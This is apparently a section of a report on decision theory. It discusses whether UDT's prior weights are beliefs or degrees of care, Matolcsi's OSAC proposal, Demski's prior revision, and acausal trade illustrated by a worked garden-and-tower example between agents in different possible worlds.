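David Matolcsi, a mathematician, treats the weights more consistently as values in his 2026 sequence of posts. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he considers a friend who gives a 50% chance to Bigfoot standing in the next room. He is at first unwilling to treat this as a matter of taste, like preferring chocolate to vanilla, so he looks for a definition of probability that would make the friend wrong. He tries betting odds, but finds that they depend on what the bettor values.

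His example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. The question is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. Suppose that at each waking she can choose between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two options.

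If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, the bet on heads is worth ½ and the bet on the random number is worth ½ × p + ½ × 2p, so the two are equal when p is 1/3. If having the same experience twice is worth no more than having it once, the value after tails is the chance of at least one chocolate, 1 − (1 − p)², and the bets are equal when p is about 0.382. Matolcsi keeps probabilities for everyday questions, such as whether it will rain, but for questions like Beauty's he prefers to ask only what to do.

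He needs weights to decide what to do in an infinite universe. Planting an apple tree seems pointless if there are already infinitely many, unless the places where trees grow have weights with a finite total. He first considers UDASSA ("universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption"). Dai proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. UDASSA applies the simplicity prior to moments of experience as well as to worlds. A moment's weight depends on the length of a program that generates the world and then finds that moment in it. Weights on worlds alone would not be enough. If a world has a weight of 2^(−N) but contains 4^N inhabited planets, it contributes 2^N to the sum, so the contributions from a series of such worlds have no finite total.

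UDASSA deals well with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from drifting atoms over an immense time after the stars have died. If that era never ends, there are infinitely more of these brains than ordinary ones. But they all seem to have almost no weight, because a description that locates one must specify when it forms, which makes it extremely long. A reader pointed out that some have a shorter description, which specifies an ordinary person and then the first copy of her to form after the stars die. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the copy has about a millionth of her weight. Matolcsi accepted the correction but thinks a millionth is still small enough to ignore, especially as one can do so little for such a brain.

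On the realist version of UDASSA, the weights measure reality fluid. Matolcsi objects that nobody could detect it. If the far side of a room had very little, a person who walked over there would not notice. She might infer that her present moment probably has a lot, but he thinks she should not rely even on this, because people at moments with little fluid may affect later moments with a lot, and they will choose badly if they wrongly assume their own moment has a lot.

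Unlike Garrabrant, he would still choose his weights freely even if the fluid existed, because he would still have to decide which worlds to care about. He imagines someone who cares only about worlds with a teapot in the asteroid belt. He would urge this person to read more philosophy, meditate and play with a toddler. If the person still cared only about those worlds afterwards, he would have no further argument. He would presumably have to respond to the gambler in the same way.

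### Obelisks and printed worlds

Fixing the weights by description length would limit this freedom, but people can change how long a description has to be. Suppose it takes 60 bits to pick out one civilisation from a billion billion, and 30 bits to specify "the one with the biggest golden obelisk". By building that obelisk, a civilisation would make its moments about a billion times as important. A party held around the obelisk would count for more than almost anything else in the universe. But only one obelisk can be the biggest, so rival civilisations would use vast resources to compete to build it. Matolcsi suspects that a real competition would involve something like computing very distant digits of π.

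In his other example, mathematicians design a universe with unlimited time and resources, and people add copies of their own minds to the program that describes it. The program is enormous, so the world it describes has almost no weight. Running the program would take forever, so people instead print it and spread copies across the galaxies. A much shorter program can then generate the new world by simulating our universe, finding its most common text and running that text as a program. The printing therefore gives the new world much more weight, and the people in it now matter a great deal.

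A reader asked whether it would help to penalise long-running programs, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed. Matolcsi thinks not, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Aliens who lived six billion years after the Big Bang would have an advantage of about one bit over us, and we could easily make up for it with a bigger obelisk.

If the weights measured reality fluid, masonry would make people more real, which is hard to believe. Garrabrant's version avoids this but still implies that we should care more about people because of masonry or ink. The printing case is also hard to fit into the formula for UDT, because there the policy affects what happens in a world but not the world's weight.

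Matolcsi's solution is to ignore obelisks and printing. If the weights express what he cares about, he can add a "no shenanigans" clause without defining exactly what counts as shenanigans. This seems reasonable for someone who treats the simplicity formula as a rough description of his concern, but it is not open to anyone who adopted the formula to avoid such judgements.

### Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care

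Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) proposes Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC). An agent has many ways of spreading concern over worlds and moments, each with its own weight. One might cover all of space and time, with concern falling by 1% every billion years after the Big Bang. If its weight is 2%, filling the universe with joy would achieve 2% of everything the agent wants. Learning that there are a hundred times as many stars would not raise the 2%. This cap also blocks Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else. Matolcsi gives existing religions about 1/10,000 of his influence, and no promised reward can increase that share.

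He estimates that only 0.1% of his concern follows mathematical simplicity. The rest goes to what he calls "mystical" distributions. One gives half its weight to the most dramatic possible world, a quarter to the next most dramatic, and so on. Others favour the best or the worst worlds. He thinks that starting with simplicity alone is cheating, because the idea appeals only to people who have already seen physics succeed. If a voice from a burning bush told him that this was the most just of all possible worlds, he would not want to reply that he had already picked a prior.

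Yet Matolcsi goes about his life much as a materialist would, because his choices affect some distributions far more than others. He sees objects falling at the same rate and no dragons, as he would expect in a simple world. He can help the dramatic worlds only in a roundabout way, for example, if a deity in one of them raises people in simple-looking worlds and later brings the good ones out. He gives such stories the same 0.1% that he gives to simplicity, then cuts it to a quarter of that because it is unnatural to influence one thing through something unrelated.

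| What he can influence | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Simple worlds, directly | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All other worlds, through a simple-looking one | 99.9% × 0.1% × ¼ | about 0.025% |

The other worlds therefore make up 0.025/0.125, or 20%, of his influence, although they have 99.9% of his concern. He lowers the 20% to 10% because he lives at a time when people may decide the whole future of the universe. This gives him far more power over simple worlds than a 13th-century peasant had, but a deity looking for good people might not care about that power. He then lowers the 10% to 1% because he has almost no idea what a deity would want, so he can do little good in those worlds even if he tries. Because of that 1%, he thinks he should cultivate virtue and perhaps call his grandparents a bit more often.

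Matolcsi admits that the numbers are "kind of made up", and points out that the initial 0.1% hardly matters because it appears on both sides. But the result does depend on using the same figure for the deities' interest in simple physics as for his own. If theirs were 1% while his stayed at 0.1%, the first result would be about 71% instead of 20%. If theirs were 0.01%, it would be about 2%. A reader asked why the two should be related, and Matolcsi answered that both depend on how strange it is to give simple physics a special value. But the deities' interests are a fact about dramatic worlds, and one human mathematician's tastes are weak evidence about what those worlds contain.

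Another reader asked what kind of update this could be, since Matolcsi has no probabilities to revise. Matolcsi replied that his policy is to get a sword if he has seen a lot of dragons, and not to get one otherwise. Someone who has seen no dragons follows this policy by not getting a sword, without changing any weights, as in ordinary UDT.

The same reasoning answers part of the wishful reader's question to Dai. Suppose someone gives 99.9% of her concern to worlds where wishing for $1,000 makes it appear in her bank account. Once she wishes and nothing appears, her choices make no difference in the worlds where the wish came true, so she acts for the worlds that get the remaining 0.1%. The reader had noticed something similar when recalling youthful experiments with wishing, all of which failed. But the gambler has not yet seen tonight's spin, and nothing he has observed reduces his influence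 on the worlds where the ball lands on 17. To exclude him, OSAC has to rely on a judgement that his way of spreading concern is unnatural.

Matolcsi worries that he could invent weights for any problem until he gets the answer he wants. One of his own examples, which shows how easy this would be, compares two theories on which there are a million worlds, each with a different value of some physical constant. All of the worlds can support life on theory A, but only one, unspecified, can on theory B. Before we consider that we are alive, the theories seem equally plausible. A common rule favours theories in proportion to how many observers like us they imply, and would make B a million times less likely than A. Matolcsi finds this too harsh. He gives a weight of 0.5 to the inhabited worlds of both theories combined, nearly all of which belong to A. He then adds 0.05 for A's inhabited worlds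 and 0.05 for B's. B's share of his influence is 0.05/0.6, or 8.3%, which sounds about right to him. But if he had added 0.2 for each theory, B's share would have been 0.2/0.9, or 22%, and nothing in OSAC favours one figure over the other. He proposes to test the framework by checking whether different people reach similar answers when they apply it to new problems.

### Whether the weights can be miscalibrated

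A forecaster's probabilities can be wrong in a way that tastes cannot. If it rains on half the days to which she gives a 10% chance of rain, she is badly calibrated. Abram Demski has used calibration to decide when it is fair to blame a decision procedure for a bad result. If we give a procedure a probability of one half that the number 17 will come up, and 17 comes up far less often, the procedure will bet on 17 and lose money because of the probability we gave it. We can fairly compare two procedures only on problems where the probabilities each receives match what happens.

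Demski argues that UDT does best on a wide class of problems that are fair in this sense, including the counterfactual mugging. But when Omega asks for the $100, a correct description of the agent's situation shows only that the coin landed tails. The agent needs its own prior to know that heads should get a weight of one half. Theories that update need only the agent's present probabilities, so Demski counts the need for a prior as a real drawback of UDT. He says one of the main philosophical questions for UDT's followers is what this prior is in real life, and which mathematical truths it should already include.

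We can't criticize the gambler's weights as poorly calibrated if they aren't forecasts. Demski's problems specify objective probabilities, which imply that the gambler loses an average of $2.70 per bet. He agrees with the calculation but doesn't care about the average. He can still fail by his own standards if he puts his chips on 18 by accident or misjudges how Omega makes its predictions.

Demski also allows an agent to be unsure what it cares about. He divides the possible worlds into groups, each representing one thing the agent might turn out to value, and requires only that no other policy be better for some groups and worse for none. If heads and tails belong to the same group, the agent pays Omega as UDT recommends. If they belong to different groups, paying helps one group and hurts the other, so the agent may refuse. An agent that wants good results only in the real world can put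 heads and tails in different groups by treating the coin as evidence about which results it wants. Demski says he has not worked out the details.

### Revising a prior

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski gives two reasons why an agent should sometimes replace its prior. The first comes from a case in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, each time because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted the agent would pay. If paying once is a good policy, so is paying forever, and UDT pays forever. Demski expects that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

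His other case is Lizard World. Suppose the agent's prior gives a weight of one half to being born on Earth and one half to being born among lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, an agent on Earth will refuse to pay Omega because of what it would have received from the lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar surroundings, and a broad prior will give weight to many such worlds.

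Dai replied that updating agents can have similar trouble. An agent that starts out nearly certain that God rewards people after death for not eating apples might never eat one. Demski thought UDT was worse off because an updating agent can at least lower the weight of such a hypothesis when evidence counts against it, while for UDT only the original weight matters. On the caring reading, though, it is hard to say what has gone wrong, because an agent that gives half its concern to Lizard World is right, by its own values, to act for its counterpart there. We can call this a failure to learn only if we suppose that the agent never really cared about the lizards that much.

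Demski supports that supposition with a story about designing an AI. The designers want it to use UDT with the human prior, but they have narrowed this prior down to two candidates and cannot tell which is right, though the AI will be able to. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and then use it, since giving each a weight of one half forever might lead to a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one. Demski thinks we are in the same position. We don't know which prior we endorse, so we should change the one we use as we learn more.

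This fits the caring reading well, because people seem to discover what they value. Dai had said in 2009 that he knew of no way to find out what his preferences should be except by listening to arguments. His opponent replied that an agent with goals should not invite other people to change them. Vladimir Nesov took a position between the two, saying that a proof can help you work out something you already wanted to know without changing what you wanted to know. Matolcsi likewise leaves the exact form of his concern, along with the rest of his moral views, to a future period of reflection. Dai later cautioned that we may first need a better account of what it means to have one set of values rather than another, since people have no built-in utility function.

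One of the people who first proposed open-minded updatelessness explained in a comment under Demski's post that they had two kinds of revision in mind. An agent may think of a possibility it had never considered, or it may change its mind about the principles for choosing a prior. Matolcsi mentions Dai's example of the first kind. Trustworthy aliens tell us they own a device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do. A simplicity prior that covers only computable worlds gives their claim a weight of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it.

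An agent whose prior is a caring measure gives no weight to worlds it hasn't thought of, but it never decided not to care about the people in them. If it later gives these worlds a tenth of its concern and reduces every other weight by a tenth, the old weights keep their proportions, so it will make the same choices as before wherever the new worlds are not involved. Changing the principle that sets the weights is more disruptive. An agent that starts favoring dramatic worlds instead of simple ones may abandon worlds for which it has made sacrifices for years.

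A critic of Demski's post objected that no revision is safe in general, because an agent cannot rule out in advance meeting someone who rewards only agents that never revise their priors, whatever their reasons. Demski was willing to accept some such losses if the agent still kept some of the benefit of being updateless. He illustrated the compromise with an agent that has $500 and expects five visits from Omega about the same coin. If the agent pays k times, it ends up with $500 − $100k after tails, and its counterpart after heads ends up with $500 + $10,000k. UDT with equal weights pays all five times. Demski instead treats the two as bargaining partners and maximises the product of their final wealth, a standard solution to bargaining problems. The agent then pays twice, which leaves $300 after tails and $20,500 after heads. The critic replied that the agent still has to pay or refuse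 on each visit, and that every refusal costs its counterpart $10,000.

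## A trade between two worlds of which only one is actual

Demski's bargain is between two versions of one agent, both of which want money. Acausal trade can also happen between different agents with different goals. The following example, which is original to this report, puts two such agents in separate possible worlds.

### Gardens and towers

Agent A lives in world 1 and wants there to be gardens. Agent B lives in world 2 and wants there to be towers. World 1 has poor soil and plenty of stone, so A can build either one garden or three towers. World 2 has rich soil and little stone, so B can build either one tower or three gardens. Only world 1 is actual, so B is a merely possible agent. A and B can never communicate, but each can work out something about how the other decides.

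Suppose A gives world 1 a weight of m and world 2 a weight of 1 − m. If both agents build what the other wants, A loses one garden in world 1 and gains three in world 2. To A, the trade is worth

−m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 4m.

If B gives world 1 a weight of n, it gains three towers there and loses one in world 2. To B, the trade is worth

3n − (1 − n) = 4n − 1.

A therefore gains if m is below 0.75, and B gains if n is above 0.25.

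| A's weight on world 1 (m) | B's weight on world 1 (n) | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

With equal weights, both agents gain 1. If each gives nine tenths of its weight to its own world, both lose 0.6. In the last row, A has updated on seeing that world 1 is actual, and it loses a whole garden in the trade and gains nothing.

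Contributors to LessWrong explain acausal trade with a similar case, in which one program values time and another values space. Either program may end up running where the resource it wants is scarce and the other resource is plentiful. Judged in advance, both do better if each serves the other's goal in such places.

### How three kinds of agent decide

An agent that updates looks at the stony ground, concludes that it is in world 1, sets m to 1 and builds its garden. If B also updates, it sets n to 0 and builds its tower. The two agents then miss a trade that each would have valued at 1 on its original weights.

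An updateless agent knows where it is just as well, but it keeps m at 0.5 and builds the three towers, even though it knows that there is no B to enjoy them and that the gardens it gets in return are not in the actual world. So refraining from updating is enough to give an agent a reason to trade with a partner that doesn't exist. This is true on both the belief reading and the caring reading, as it was in the counterfactual mugging.

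The two readings give the same sum, 3 − 4m, but justify the towers differently. On the belief reading, world 2 had an even chance of being the actual world, and the trade was a bet in which A would either lose one garden or win three. A lost the bet, so it gives up a garden. But A exists only in world 1, so it could never have made this bet, and Stuart Armstrong's series *Acausal trade* deliberately leaves out such trade "before existence". On the caring reading, A knows that only world 1 is actual but values a garden in world 2 just as much as one in world 1. It gives up one garden and gets three, so by its own standards it hasn't lost anything.

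The sums can differ if A's values do not add up world by world. In a comment on *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, Garrabrant wrote that he cares about worlds differently than he would if only one of them existed, selected by chance, and he attributed this to risk aversion. Suppose A would have one garden in each world without the trade, and that the value of gardens to A grows with the square root of their number. If only one world is actual, the trade is a gamble between no gardens and four. Its expected value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, the same as the value of one garden, so A is indifferent. For an agent that adds up the gardens in both worlds before valuing them, the trade raises the total from two to four and the value from about 1.41 to 2, so this agent has a clear reason to trade.

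### What the trade still requires

A's values have to extend to events in world 2. If A wants gardens so that it can walk in them, three gardens in a world without A are worth nothing to it, however much weight that world has.

*Counterfactual trade*, a LessWrong post by owencb, shows how concern can extend to another world when the agents do have counterparts there. A woman can help her neighbour, and she can easily imagine a world in which their positions are reversed. The neighbour's counterpart in that world can imagine the woman's world too. The woman helps her neighbour, and the neighbour's counterpart helps the woman's counterpart. This works as long as the woman cares about her own counterpart and the neighbour's counterpart cares about the neighbour. The result resembles the golden rule. The post suggests that people feel less obliged to strangers because it is harder to imagine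 changing places with them.

A commenter objected that the reversed scenario may not be a recognisable possibility, because a slaveowner in the early 19th-century United States could hardly have been the slave of the man he owned unless both had been completely different people. owencb agreed that many counterfactuals are underspecified, but answered that the slaveowner could instead trade with a scenario in which the other man has some other kind of power over him. The example of gardens and towers avoids this difficulty, because A does not need a counterpart in world 2 to want gardens there.

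World 2 must also have enough weight compared with world 1 and with any worlds that pull the other way. Suppose that in world 3 an agent C dislikes towers, and builds three gardens if it expects A not to build any. If the three worlds have weights of w₁, w₂ and w₃, building the towers is worth

−w₁ + 3w₂ − 3w₃

to A. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this is −0.2, and A should build its garden. Without C, it would have been 0.4. Sceptics on the forum regard this as a general problem. They argue that for any partner someone describes to you, there are many others who want something different, as there are many gods besides the one in Pascal's wager. They add that there are far too many possible partners for even a superintelligence to examine one by one. A defender has to show that the gains and losses do not cancel out. The caring reading can do this by giving some worlds more weight, but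 then the case for the trade depends on A's taste in worlds.

Next, the two decisions must depend on each other. Let p be the probability that B builds gardens if A builds towers, and q the probability that B builds them if A does not. Building the towers is then worth

−m + 3(1 − m)(p − q)

to A. If p and q are equal, A gives up a garden and gets nothing for it, even if B is certain to build gardens. With m at 0.5, p − q has to be more than a third. With m at 0.7, it has to be more than about 0.78. The caring reading does not turn p and q into degrees of concern. They describe A's uncertainty about how B's reasoning comes out.

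A and B are not copies of each other, and they want different things. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to the idea that agents across the universe can gain by cooperating without contact, notes that the link between two agents' decisions weakens as the agents become less alike. It adds that the strength of the link depends on the decision, so two agents might be closely linked in choosing whether to trade but hardly at all in choosing what to have for lunch.

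Agents can also disagree about how strong the link is without ever discovering who is right. In an example from another forum post, Alice considers publicly committing to cooperate. She examines Bob's program and concludes that he would react badly, so she doesn't commit. Bob has examined his own likely response and thinks he would have cooperated. Since Alice never commits, neither learns who was right, and they can go on missing such opportunities indefinitely. A partial remedy mentioned in the post is to cooperate at random now and then to see what happens. This can't help A, which never observes what B does.

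Finally, B has to give weight to world 1. If B updates, n falls to 0 and B builds its tower, so A gains nothing by refusing to update. Armstrong points out in *Acausal trade* that agents with no causal connection to you know only general statistics about you. If you are unusual, you can't tell them that you exist and that they should trade with you more. On the belief reading, A's certainty about world 1 therefore doesn't help B, which has to estimate how likely such a world was. On the caring reading, B doesn't need to think world 1 is likely, but it must have thought of that world and put at least a quarter of its concern there.

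### Partners with different weights

On the belief reading, it would be odd for A to start with m = 0.9 and B with n = 0.1. Neither has observed anything yet, so they have the same evidence, and it is natural to suspect that at least one of them is mistaken, as Matolcsi suspected of his friend who expected Bigfoot next door. On the caring reading, m = 0.9 only means that A would not give up a garden in world 1 for fewer than nine in world 2. B can have a different exchange rate for its towers without disagreeing with A about any fact.

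Nesov compared this with logic in a comment on *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*. Two theories can use the same sentences but disagree about which are true because they have different axioms. Likewise, two agents might describe the same events but care about them to different degrees.

Matolcsi and Richard Ngo discussed what this means for trade in the comments on Matolcsi's earlier post, *"The Solomonoff prior is malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. Matolcsi, who then thought an objective measure of "realness" might exist, asked whether Ngo believed that we choose a prior as we choose our ethics and can later bargain with beings who have chosen another. Ngo said yes, but expected facts of logic and mathematics to make some priors much more intuitive than others, so the choice would be "somewhat arbitrary but not totally arbitrary". He admitted that this did not yet explain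 why expecting an experience feels so real.

Two agents with different weights can still look for terms that suit both. Suppose A builds towers on a share y of its land, and B builds gardens on a share x. A gains if y/x is below 3(1 − m)/m, and B gains if y/x is above (1 − n)/(3n). If m and n are both 0.2, an equal exchange fails because B lives in the world that both care about more, but any ratio y/x between 4/3 and 12 benefits both. For example, if A builds towers on all its land and B builds gardens on half, A gains 1 and B gains 0.2.

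Agents with the same weights can always find such terms, though they may be very unequal. Suppose both agents use the simplicity prior, and world 1 takes 20 more bits to describe than world 2. A then has to build towers on about 350,000 plots for every plot on which B builds gardens, so an agent in a complicated world can trade with one in a simple world only if it has far more to offer.

When the weights differ, there may be no terms that both agents accept. With m = 0.9 and n = 0.1, A insists on a ratio below 1/3 and B on one above 3. Both could gain a lot if they cared as much about each other's worlds as about their own, but neither is making a mistake. But if A cares mostly about world 2 and B mostly about world 1, each gains 2.6 from an equal exchange. So the partners do not need similar weights, and some differences help.

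An agent can also gain by becoming more parochial. Suppose A and B split the gains by maximising the product of their individual gains, as Demski did with the agent and its counterpart. When both start with equal weights, each uses all its land for the other. If A came to care more about its own world, so that m rose to 0.7, and B could predict this, A would have to use only about 81% of its land for B. Judged by A's original weights, its gain would rise from 1 to about 1.1. But if A moved to m = 0.8 and B to n = 0.2, no terms would be acceptable to both, and each would lose the original gain. If the weights are beliefs, A could use this tactic only by adopting a belief it has no evidence for, whereas if they are concern, no standard of truth rules the tactic out.

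A rate of exchange, like Ada's and Ben's choices, doesn't show how much is due to the weight on a world and how much to the value of the goods there. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi looks for a good with a constant value and suggests a happy planet that appears far away, unaffected by events on Earth, but notes that such a planet may matter less if the universe is already full of life. Similarly, if world 2 has gardens everywhere, A may want nine more gardens there for each one it gives up at home without caring any less about world 2. This doesn't matter for bargaining, because B only needs to know the rate.

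### Nesov's account of coordination

Nesov has argued in forum comments that acausal trade is about widening the scope of coordination. Agents in different places, times or possibilities can decide together what to do, and each then carries out its part of a shared policy. A person does this with herself when she writes a shopping list in the morning and follows it in the afternoon. An updateless agent does it across situations that cannot all occur. But UDT assumes that the agent in each situation will follow the same policy, and does not explain how A and B, who start as strangers, come to share one.

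In Nesov's account, the trading partners are abstract computations, and their instances carry out the deal. A's decision procedure is a piece of mathematics, so B can reason about it in world 2 without any contact with world 1. The gardener in world 1 is an instance of that procedure, and the procedure controls what happens there through the gardener's ordinary causal effects.

Real agents are too complicated to predict in full, so Nesov proposes that they coordinate through a much smaller computation, a "contract" or "adjudicator". It contains only what the partners know in common about each other, and each partner lets the result influence part of its behavior. For A and B, it might be the rule "if you can make at least twice as much of what the other wants as of what you want, do so". Laws, social norms and moral principles work similarly, because many people follow them in a narrow part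 of their lives and can rely on others to do the same.

A can work out what the rule requires of B without simulating B, because the rule gives the same answer wherever anyone applies it. Nesov's example is that 23 + 17 is 40 no matter who adds the numbers, or why. The partners also have to accept the contract before they know what it will require of them. If A followed it only when the answer suited A, A's decision would no longer be linked to B's.

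One participant asked how anyone could know that a huge, messy agent on the other side would follow the contract, "instead of laughing at you" for wasting resources. Nesov replied that your part is only to follow it, and that its terms can depend on how many agents are likely to follow it, which can be judged for whole classes of agents without identifying any one of them. The participant found this too abstract and asked for particular cases. The reply helps with the problem of modelling an entire alien mind. But p − q still depends on how many agents like B would adopt the contract and on whether A's adopting it makes them more likely to, and moving this estimate into the contract doesn't make it easier.

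Others reject the idea that an agent is a computation. A critic in another discussion considers algorithms to be abstractions that we use to describe physical processes. On this view, A is a physical thing in world 1 and has no reason to care what some mathematical procedure would do in world 2. Dai prefers algorithms because a program that knows its own code can define the consequences of an action as whatever follows logically from the code producing that action. Dai does not know how to apply this to humans, who don't know their own code, and suspects that this difficulty may count against the approach.

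Nesov's account explains how A's choice could be linked to B's even if B never exists, but not why A should want the gardens. If A values only gardens in the actual world, it can understand the contract perfectly and still have no reason to follow it after seeing world 1.

### A policy that works whichever world is actual

Suppose A and B both accept the caring reading and give the two worlds equal weight. They will choose the same policies whether world 1 alone is actual, world 2 alone is actual, or both are. Which world is actual determines which buildings get built, but neither agent needs to know this to make its choice. If someone proved to A that world 2 was actual, A would still build what it had planned to build.

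B is in the same position as A. B calls world 2 actual, and Lewis held that people in every world do the same with theirs. Suppose A ignores B because B isn't actual. If B reasons the same way, it will ignore A, and there will be one garden and one tower instead of three of each, which is worse by both agents' weights. A can reply that B doesn't exist and so can't reason, but A would have to give the same reply if it were in B's place. A rule of ignoring people in other worlds therefore makes both partners worse off by their own standards.

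Matolcsi says that he likes to imagine other worlds as real but that calling them real ultimately makes no difference. Even someone who believes in a single world has to weigh infinitely many hypotheses about what it is like, just as someone who believes in many worlds has to weigh the worlds. This argument works for hypotheses that are still open, but less well for world 2, which A's own observations have ruled out. Someone who uses weights only because he doesn't know which world he is in can drop world 2 once he learns that he isn't in it.

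### Why world 2 should have any weight

The formula 3 − 4m contains no term for existence, but A may have taken existence into account when choosing m. A reader of *Counterfactual trade* asked how anyone could trade with a figment of their own imagination. owencb answered that the partners may be real people elsewhere in a large multiverse, and also that pretending to trade with an imaginary partner is a convenient rule of thumb, which leads to better results with real people who follow the same rule. Another participant described someone who helps a friend without expecting repayment, because the friend "would have done the same for me". The sceptical reader called this altruism towards a real friend.

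In owencb's first answer, the trade depends on the partner existing, and in the second, it depends on the benefits existing. Neither answer would give A a reason to build towers for B if A is sure that world 2 is not real and that nobody in world 1 will ever repay it. The caring reading offers a third answer, that A simply wants there to be gardens in world 2.

In a discussion of simulators, a commenter on Matolcsi's earlier post objected that "Non-existent beings have no leverage whatsoever". This is true if leverage means power over something in the actual world. But B decides whether to build the gardens, so B has leverage over an agent that wants them. The question is whether anyone would want them after learning that world 2 is not actual.

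Most ordinary concern seems to stop once we are certain that its object never existed. One defence of acausal trade is that we care about things that may not exist. Its example is someone who reads that a valuable artefact in a distant country has been destroyed, and then reads that it never existed. She may well be upset while she is unsure, but if she becomes certain that it never existed, she will probably be relieved. Her concern was for an artefact that might be real, and the belief reading describes it well. A's concern for gardens has to continue even after A learns that the gardens do not exist.

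*PSA* (2026), a LessWrong post about this dispute, complains that a caring measure seems "a bit unmotivated", because our probabilities should not depend entirely on our preferences. It suggests doing without a measure and adding up everything we care about across all possible realities, using a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. For two finite worlds, this gives each world equal weight, so A and B would trade. For infinitely many worlds, the post concedes, the total seems to depend on the order in which one adds them up. Choosing an order raises much the same difficulty as choosing weights, and the only principled order may be one that again favours simple worlds. The proposal also assumes that the other realities exist, which someone who believes in only one actual world denies.

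Garrabrant's own weights depend on his view of existence. He had agreed that if anyone discovered an objective measure over worlds, it would replace his subjective one. In another reply under *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, he wrote that if there is a true measure, it is reasonably likely to be "100% at one possible universe". Together, these remarks imply that if he learned that existence was a real property and that only our world had it, he would stop giving weight to the others. He can give weight to a world like B's because he thinks that being actual means only being part of one's own surroundings.

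Suppose A shares this attitude but isn't sure that Garrabrant is right about existence. It assigns probability r to the view that exactly one world exists, in which case it would care only about that world. Otherwise, it cares equally about both. If A updates on what it sees, then on the one-world view the world that exists must be world 1, so m is r + (1 − r)/2 and the trade is worth 1 − 2r. A should build the towers only if r is below one half. If A is updateless about this evidence too, it divides r equally between the two worlds and m stays at 0.5, so it builds the towers whatever r is. But then r/2 of world 2's weight comes from A's earlier belief that world 2 might be the one that exists, and only the remaining (1 − r)/2 is concern for gardens that may not exist.

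## Deals that cover worlds in which the agent does not exist

Agent A exists only in world 1, so A could never have signed a contract with B before finding out which world was actual. Stuart Armstrong used this difficulty to argue against such deals in a 2017 post in his series *Acausal trade*. Suppose Omega tells you that there was an even chance that someone else would have been born in your place. That person would have had values V′, which seem to you stupid and radically different from your own values V. Armstrong asks whether you have any reason to serve V′.

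You might have reason to do something for V′, values you don't hold, if all possible agents ought to keep to an ideal trade agreement based on a prior over the values they could have had, and not on who happens to exist. An agent with values V′ would have done something for your values, V. Armstrong thinks the argument for this agreement only superficially resembles the argument for UDT and similar theories. He argues that an existing agent never profits from a deal with agents that don't exist.

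### Why the insurance comes too late

Armstrong begins with Newcomb's problem, in which a better decision theory does bring a profit. Omega offers the agent an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, which contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory considers only the effects of a choice. It recommends taking both boxes because their contents can no longer change, and its followers leave with $1,000. Functional decision theory (FDT) takes into account that the prediction and the choice both depend on the agent's decision procedure. Its followers take only the closed box and leave with $1,000,000. Even an agent already facing the boxes therefore has a reason to switch to FDT.

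An agent that thinks of the counterfactual mugging in advance should commit itself to paying. But if it first hears of the problem when Omega says that the coin landed tails, paying loses it $100 and gains it nothing. Armstrong concludes that an agent that understands FDT's account of predictions, but has not yet bound itself to act on it, should refuse to pay. It was lucky to learn the result before making any commitment, and has no reason to give up that advantage.

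Armstrong supports this with a variant in which Omega asks for money because 17 × 19 = 323. Before the agent has worked out the product, it could commit itself to paying. Armstrong thinks it should clearly do the multiplication instead, but by his own standard of profit, it should commit itself while it is still unsure. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that the product is 323, and the stakes are Nesov's, committing then is worth $4,950 to it. Multiplying first and then refusing is worth nothing, because Omega rewards only agents that it predicts would have paid.

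This objection doesn't affect Armstrong's main case, because nobody has a moment of uncertainty before existing. From the start of your life, a deal with the holder of V′ makes you give something up and gives you nothing in the world you live in. Armstrong compares it to insurance against never existing, which is always too late because anyone who could buy it already exists.

Someone could have simulated both people before either was born and let them negotiate. Each simulation would benefit from agreeing, but the person eventually born still would not benefit from keeping the agreement, unless she was unsure whether she was the simulation. In this post, Armstrong gives up his earlier argument that it should make no difference whether a predictor simulates an agent or predicts it in some other way.

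Armstrong allows two exceptions. First, if a large network of agents has committed itself to the universal agreement and enforces it, keeping to it may be profitable, but then you comply because of what existing agents will do. Second, if modal realism is true, worlds without you are real, and if you care about what happens in them, you will want to make deals that cover them. Armstrong regards this as ordinary acausal trade, because he sees no philosophical difference between another real world and a part of our own world that we can never affect.

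The universal agreement would also be hard to apply. Elsewhere in the series, Armstrong points out that it would make all agents maximise one joint utility function, and asks how they could come to share a prior over values. The result could depend heavily on that prior. If the prior gave equal weight to agents who hate gardens and agents who love them, their preferences would cancel out, and A would have no more reason to plant a garden than to dig one up. Armstrong still lists such deals as a possibility.

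In a later forum discussion about insurance between civilisations, one participant remarked that nobody shares a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Another replied that the smoker could have joined at age ten. Armstrong's agent had no such earlier time at which it could have joined. Nate Soares, who took part in the discussion, denied that commitments were needed. When he compares the ways things could go, none is marked as the real one, so he prefers whichever whole collection of branches is better. But the branches he discussed were parts of a multiverse, and Armstrong's second exception already covers those if they are real.

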